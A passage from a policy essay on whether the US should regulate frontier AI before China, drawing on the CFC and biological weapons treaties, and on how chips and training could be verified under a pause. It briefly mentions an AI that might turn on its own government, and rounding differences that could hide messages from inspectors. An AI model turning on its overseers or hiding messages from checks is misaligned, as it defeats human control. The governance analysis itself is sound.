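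The argument doesn't work for rules that cost little. If the limit costs only 3, A gains 1 by adopting it whatever B does. A can't credibly threaten to go without the limit, so it loses no bargaining power by adopting it first. Regulating first can also lower B's cost. If A works out how to test models cheaply and B's cost falls from 6 to 3, B will want the same rule for its own benefit.

So waiting makes sense for expensive limits, but little sense for incident reporting or protection against theft. It also makes sense only if the government intends to bargain. Trump has rejected limits on both countries, so he isn't saving a limit on training to trade for a Chinese one, and refusing to regulate gives him no negotiating advantage.

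Acting first also carries the risk that rivals will free-ride, or that countries will become so attached to their own rules that they can't agree on common ones. Both happened when governments tried to protect the ozone layer.

### CFCs: nine years from a national ban to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers put these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Spray cans accounted for about half of American use, and in March 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community did much less, freezing its production capacity in 1980 and asking for a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in spray cans.

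The American ban sharply cut domestic emissions from spray cans, and consumers barely noticed. But it did not cover other uses, which grew both in the United States and abroad. By the mid-1980s, world production was back near its 1974 peak.

The national rules also got in the way of an agreement. In the negotiations that followed, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed extending their own ban on CFCs in spray cans worldwide. The Europeans proposed extending their own cap on production capacity, and their factories had capacity to spare. Each side wanted a treaty that would require changes mainly from the other, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limits on CFCs.

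Two months later, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. American producers also faced the prospect of more rules at home, because a 1977 law let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate anything likely to damage the ozone layer, and an environmental group had sued to make the agency use that power. In September 1986 the producers came out in favour of international limits, which would at least also apply to their foreign competitors.

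The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It would take effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. This is the conditional offer from the example above, because no country had to make expensive cuts until most of the others had promised to do the same. In 1990 the members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the cuts, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards.

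The 1978 ban deserves some of the credit for the 1987 treaty. It showed that spray cans worked without CFCs, and the law behind it let American negotiators make promises they could keep. But the treaty took another nine years, and the threat of further regulation, the news from Antarctica and the prospect of substitutes for the remaining uses probably did more to bring it about. The United States also still had something to bargain with in 1987 because it had banned only the uses that were easiest to replace.

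### Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors

A US decision to give up biological weapons led to an international agreement in less than two and a half years. President Nixon renounced the weapons on 25 November 1969 without asking for anything in return, and ordered the military to destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. Britain had already proposed a treaty, but the Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. The Soviet Union gave up that demand in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

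Nixon could renounce biological weapons first because the United States had nuclear weapons, and his advisers saw little military use for germs that might blow back on American troops. They also worried that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In terms of the earlier example, the United States gave up so little that it came out ahead whatever the Soviet Union did.

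The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a weapons programme and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders had no confirmation of the leak until Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted it in 1992.

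Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better. So the American example helped persuade the Soviet Union to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, but not to comply with it. For one country's restraint to persuade a rival, the rival has to be able to verify it, and the Soviet government had little way of doing so even if it had wanted to.

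The United States joined the treaty in 1975, before its domestic law was complete. Congress made it a crime for private citizens to develop biological weapons only in 1990. The delay mattered little because the weapons had belonged to the military, so Nixon could carry out a promise to stop by giving an order as commander in chief.

### How far the two cases apply to AI

Private companies build frontier AI, so a president can't end a training run the way Nixon ended the biological weapons programme. Domestic law therefore matters more for AI than it did for biological weapons. The CFC case is a better guide here. The American government had legal power over the chemical companies before it negotiated a treaty, and the companies supported one once they expected to face limits anyway.

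AI companies may respond in the same way, since some of their leaders already want shared rules. Roytburg points out that a few rich companies could meet such rules most easily, so they may want to burden smaller competitors as well as foreign ones. The ozone layer benefited even though the chemical producers were also thinking of their competitors.

In both histories, the country that went first gave up something it could easily do without. The nearest equivalents in AI are tests, incident reports and better security. A long pause in training is different because a country might have to give up the capabilities it values most. If either the United States or the Soviet Union had discovered that the other had kept its biological weapons, it would still have had its nuclear deterrent. A country that stopped training while its rival secretly continued might lose a lead it could not recover.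 Because cheating would do more damage, an agreement on training would need the checks that the 1972 convention lacked.

The ozone hole was alarming, but the damage built up over decades, which left time for a treaty. AI has had its own warnings this year, and the September statement refers to them. Chatham House thinks that lasting international rules for AI may come only after a crisis has made the danger of doing nothing obvious. If so, national regulation has a further use, because governments that already have inspectors and incident records could reach an agreement much faster once a crisis made them willing to cooperate. But no government can count on a crisis that is frightening enough to change minds and still small enough to recover from.

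A legislature can regulate now and still keep its bargaining power. Congress could require tests and incident reports immediately, since those are worth having whatever China does. It could also pass a limit on training that would start only when China adopted an equivalent one, much as the Montreal Protocol took effect only after ratification by countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Such a law would show Beijing that the American offer was real and that the government had the power to carry it out. Congress would also have to say what evidence of a Chinese limit it would accept.

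## Could an agreement between rivals be checked, and would it last?

Because secret cheating on a training limit could cost the other side its lead, each government would want proof that its rival had stopped.

One of the most detailed proposals for getting that proof is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). It is a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They let AI improve under joint rules until it matches the best human experts in 2035, then pause until 2040 while researchers work out how to control anything more capable. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. He and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

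*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter. It would halt dangerous advances but let people keep the AI they already have. Both proposals rely on keeping track of chips.

### Finding and counting the chips

A training method fits on a memory stick, but the chips that run it fill large buildings. That makes computing power one of the most promising things to verify, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how Plan A would do it:

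1. Both governments establish where all existing chips are, using declarations and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.
2. Auditors in the chip factories follow new chips to licensed data centres.
3. Each side moves its existing chips into licensed data centres too, and the other side's auditors can inspect them.
4. Frontier training happens only there, and monitoring equipment shows both governments what the chips are doing.

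Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Proving that no other chips exist is much harder. Plan A estimates that 98.5% of chips could be accounted for. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, located the data centres that hold just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million without an identified owner. Reaching 98.5% would therefore depend heavily on honest declarations and access to company records.

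Smuggling makes those records less reliable, because they presumably list chips smuggled into China as being somewhere else. China would have to declare those chips, which it might do if the agreement included an amnesty.

Satellites can find undeclared data centres without the other side's consent. They reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If 1.5% of China's computing power went undetected, that would be about 42,000 H100-equivalents, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of the country's total. Five sites just under 10 megawatts could hold that many.

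### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips doesn't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Measuring electricity use is one way to tell. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But that result came from cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the training.

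Researchers are starting to work on ways to check an agreement. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200, including periods when the chip was secretly training while it was supposed to be serving a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks at whole data centres, but uses data generated from a model because real data wasn't available.

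Inspectors could also make the operator repeat some of the work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records a time-stamped fingerprint of all the traffic entering and leaving the data centre. The operator must later show that the jobs it declared would produce exactly that traffic. This requires the same job to give the same answer twice, but AI models often produce small rounding differences, which a cheater could use to hide messages. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that inspectors can reproduce a model's answers exactly if they know certain settings.

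Inspectors would need to rerun only a small share of the recorded jobs. If they reran one in 1,000, chosen at random, an operator who falsified 1,000 records would have a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one who falsified 5,000 would have less than a 1% chance. Rerunning a job only confirms that the declaration was true, so someone would still have to decide whether the agreement allows the job.

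Another option is to make training physically difficult. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge updates, whereas chips that serve customers mostly send text. If inspectors capped each rack of chips at 10 megabytes a second, sending a single update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take more than a day. Developers could respond with training methods that exchange updates less often. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that work on converting data centres so that they can only serve models is partly under way.

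Chips that count their own calculations would be more convenient than any of these methods, but they don't exist yet in a form that inspectors could trust. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to install enough. Even if work had begun when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026, the chips wouldn't be in wide use until sometime between late 2031 and 2034. That would be before Plan A's pause but after its agreement, so the agreement would have to start with inspectors and external sensors.

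| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Chips leaving a declared site | Undeclared sites; what the chips are doing | Yes |
| Factory and customer records | New chips going to unlicensed buyers | Chips already smuggled | Yes, if companies open their records |
| Satellites | Large undeclared data centres | Sites below about 10 megawatts | Yes |
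| Power and current sensors | Training passed off as other work | Possibly, training that imitates other work well | Only for rough checks |
| Rerunning declared jobs | False declarations | Anything on hidden chips | In development |
| Metering on the chip | Training above an agreed limit | Older chips without meters | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects with many staff | A small, loyal team | Yes |

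Interviews may be the most underrated of these checks. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors but only four include interviews or other human intelligence. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989, was Western governments' main source on the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which satellites had not revealed.

### Small projects and better algorithms

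Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other checks do, because the number of chips needed for a dangerous model may keep falling. If that number falls by two-thirds a year, then after three years 42,000 hidden chips could do what 1.1 million could at the start.

Plan A calculates that a country using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage, partly because the plan tries to slow improvements in algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects and says that team members had different intuitions about them.

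A critic who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover a method that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, and that Plan A would make this problem worse by requiring companies to publish their research. One of the plan's authors answered that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to tougher rules if they became politically possible. The critic has found a real weakness, because if both governments had such a method, either could use it in secret and inspectors in the large data centres would not detect it. The agreement would then last only if each government feared the result enough to refrain, even if it expected the other to go ahead.

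### Why both sides would cheat without monitoring

Suppose the checks work fairly well. Gan asks whether two rivals would then keep a 36-month pause. In the model, a country values its survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at 4, and the two countries would share control equally unless one got ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and advancing costs 0.8. This gives four payoffs:

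- Both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 for each.
- One breaks out and the other doesn't respond: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 for the one that breaks out.
- The country that waits in that case: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- Both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 for each.

If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, the country gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Each country therefore advances whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 by both pausing.

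Monitoring can change this. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the other country would get only 0.6 by waiting. Cheating is therefore a gamble that yields 3.2 if undetected and 1.0 if caught in time. It is worth no more than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement if the chance of getting caught is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

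The amount of monitoring this takes depends on how long the other country has to respond. At the start of the pause, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stands still. If inspectors would make an average of m findings a month, their chance of catching a breakout within those 12 months is 1 − e^(−12m). For that chance to be 32%, m must be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months.

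Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that. Gan sets this reduction at 27 for each unit of m, the number of findings a month. The most either country would accept is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The agreement is possible because it needs only 0.032.

### Why the agreement weakens with time

During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. The capability gap between them does not narrow, but the later a country starts cheating, the more computing power it has and the faster it catches up. The other country then has less time to respond, and inspectors have to find violations more quickly.

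| Months into the pause | Time to catch up, in months | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, cooperation is worth less than racing, which has a value of 1.0. The two are equal at month 18.9, when the time to catch up has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would think it worthwhile.

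A fixed inspection standard can therefore become useless over time, even if inspectors keep meeting it. Inspectors who took ten months to detect a breakout would be fast enough at the start of the pause. A year later they would be too slow, because a cheater who broke out then would catch up in 8.6 months.

Gan calculates how other assumptions would move the date.

| Change | Last month in which both would cooperate |
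|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, with checks | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not every six | 10.9 |
| Equal computing power, with one country six months behind | Never |
| Equal countries, where a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

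Shared safety research helps by making the pause safer. Gan assumes that it cuts the risk during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, so both countries have more to lose by cheating. With half-price monitoring, the date is 31.8 only because too little of the pause remains by then for a cheater to catch up.

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. Plan A addresses the problem of growing computing power by proposing to destroy any data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the countries could build them abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

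If this worked, a country that broke out of the agreement would soon have only the chips it started with, which would slow or even stop Gan's clock. But each government could also cripple the other's economy. In Plan A's scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, because AI does most other work. A government that feared losing its data centres in a crisis might use its own kill switch first.

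### How far to trust the game

In this model, monitoring that catches 32% of breakouts is enough to deter them, but a country that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even at the ceiling of 0.056 findings a month, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, and both countries would pay for this only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes. Governments that believe the loser could lose everything would probably insist on a rate of about 10%.

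The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. When he replaces the game's risks with those from his own model of AI development, where a race is 80% likely to end in catastrophe, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to 10.4. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that a country would rather let its rival cheat than restart. If racing at full speed carries a 25% risk for a single country, cooperation lasts only until month 0.1, because there is less to gain from pausing. The exact dates therefore mean little, but the shrinking response time is a more reliable result because it requires only that computing power keeps growing while capabilities stand still.

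In Gan's game, racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed and paid for inspectors, because each will cheat if it expects the other to. The game has only one round. Renewing the agreement regularly could make cooperation easier, because a country that cheated would also lose the benefits of later rounds.

### What inspectors might learn

Expense may not be the main drawback of monitoring. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. By comparison, American AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

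Exposing secrets could do more harm than the expense of monitoring. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan cites their argument but counts only the resources spent on monitoring. In AI, a complete register of data centres would also be a list of targets for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. Inspectors who saw how the leading country trained its models could take the methods home, and the leader would lose more than its rival.

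Some checks reveal less than others. A sensor on a power cable shows roughly what kind of work a chip is doing, but not which model it is working on. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts that overall figures, such as the share of computing power used for training, would be enough on their own. It proposes a system meant to protect users' privacy, but that system is still at the design stage.

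Plan A mostly accepts the loss of secrecy. Companies would publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo considers it an advantage that other companies and countries would catch up. In Gan's model, this catching up is a drawback, because a cheater gets ahead at once when the countries are equally capable, and an agreement works only if a decisive lead would take a long time to build. Plan A's openness would make cheating easier to see but leave less time to respond, and Plan A would need to show that the first effect is larger.

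### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles while each had thousands pointed at the other, so rivals can reach an agreement without trusting each other. They relied on satellites to check compliance with the first limits, set in 1972. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory.

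An AI agreement should in some ways be easier than a nuclear one. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export control list is made by between six and 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies. Kokotajlo adds that a country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, whereas its own AI might, so each government has a selfish reason to hold back that it never had with nuclear weapons.

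Cheating is more dangerous in AI than in nuclear arms control, however. A superpower that hid 50 extra warheads would still have faced thousands in return, but a hidden AI project might produce a lasting advantage. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a given model needs, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago.

The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its detection deadlines on how long nuclear material would take to turn into a weapon. It aims to detect the diversion of bomb-ready plutonium within about a month, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium. An AI agreement could similarly base its deadlines on catch-up time, and would have to shorten them as the pause went on. Ansari also recommends copying the agency's standard for equipment, that tampering should leave evidence. It is probably unrealistic to make equipment that a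 government can't tamper with.

Good verification doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits in its 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States left the deal in 2018. Russia suspended New START in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Plan A would have to survive from 2029 to 2040, through at least two American presidential elections.

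An agreement would also need a way to settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing power but has no procedure for deciding what to do next, such as when to let capabilities rise or whether a suspicious training run was a violation. One of the plan's authors replied by inviting better ideas and arguing that handling such questions case by case would still improve on the present. That may be true for a few years. But in Gan's game, a two-month delay in responding makes cooperation end eight months sooner, and governments without a procedure could easily argue for more than two months.

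### What each government must be able to enforce at home

Companies own most of the chips. Under Plan A, which has no global regulator, each country would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check the results.

Under an agreement with China, the US government would need legal power to make companies declare their chips, admit foreign inspectors and stop a training run. It would also have to check the declarations itself. Ansari finds that the United States, the EU and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them. If a company gave false figures, the US government would unknowingly pass them on to the Chinese government, which might reasonably treat this as cheating.

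Belfield suggests a domestic check that could later help verify an agreement between rivals. Auditors would send a puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether a chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft by hidden projects.

China's government can give its companies orders more easily, but other countries would find it harder to confirm that the companies had obeyed. Employees who reported a secret state project would take an enormous risk. Inspectors would need private interviews with staff, and probably a promise that witnesses could leave the country. An agreement would also have to cover military data centres, which both governments would be most reluctant to open.

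Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, since much of Chinese progress builds on American work. Regulating first would also put the necessary powers in place before the pause began. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law letting international inspectors into private chemical plants until October 1998, and those inspections began only in 2000. That law also allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The three-year delay did little harm to the chemical weapons treaty, but a similar delay would last longer than Gan's two countries would keep their agreement.
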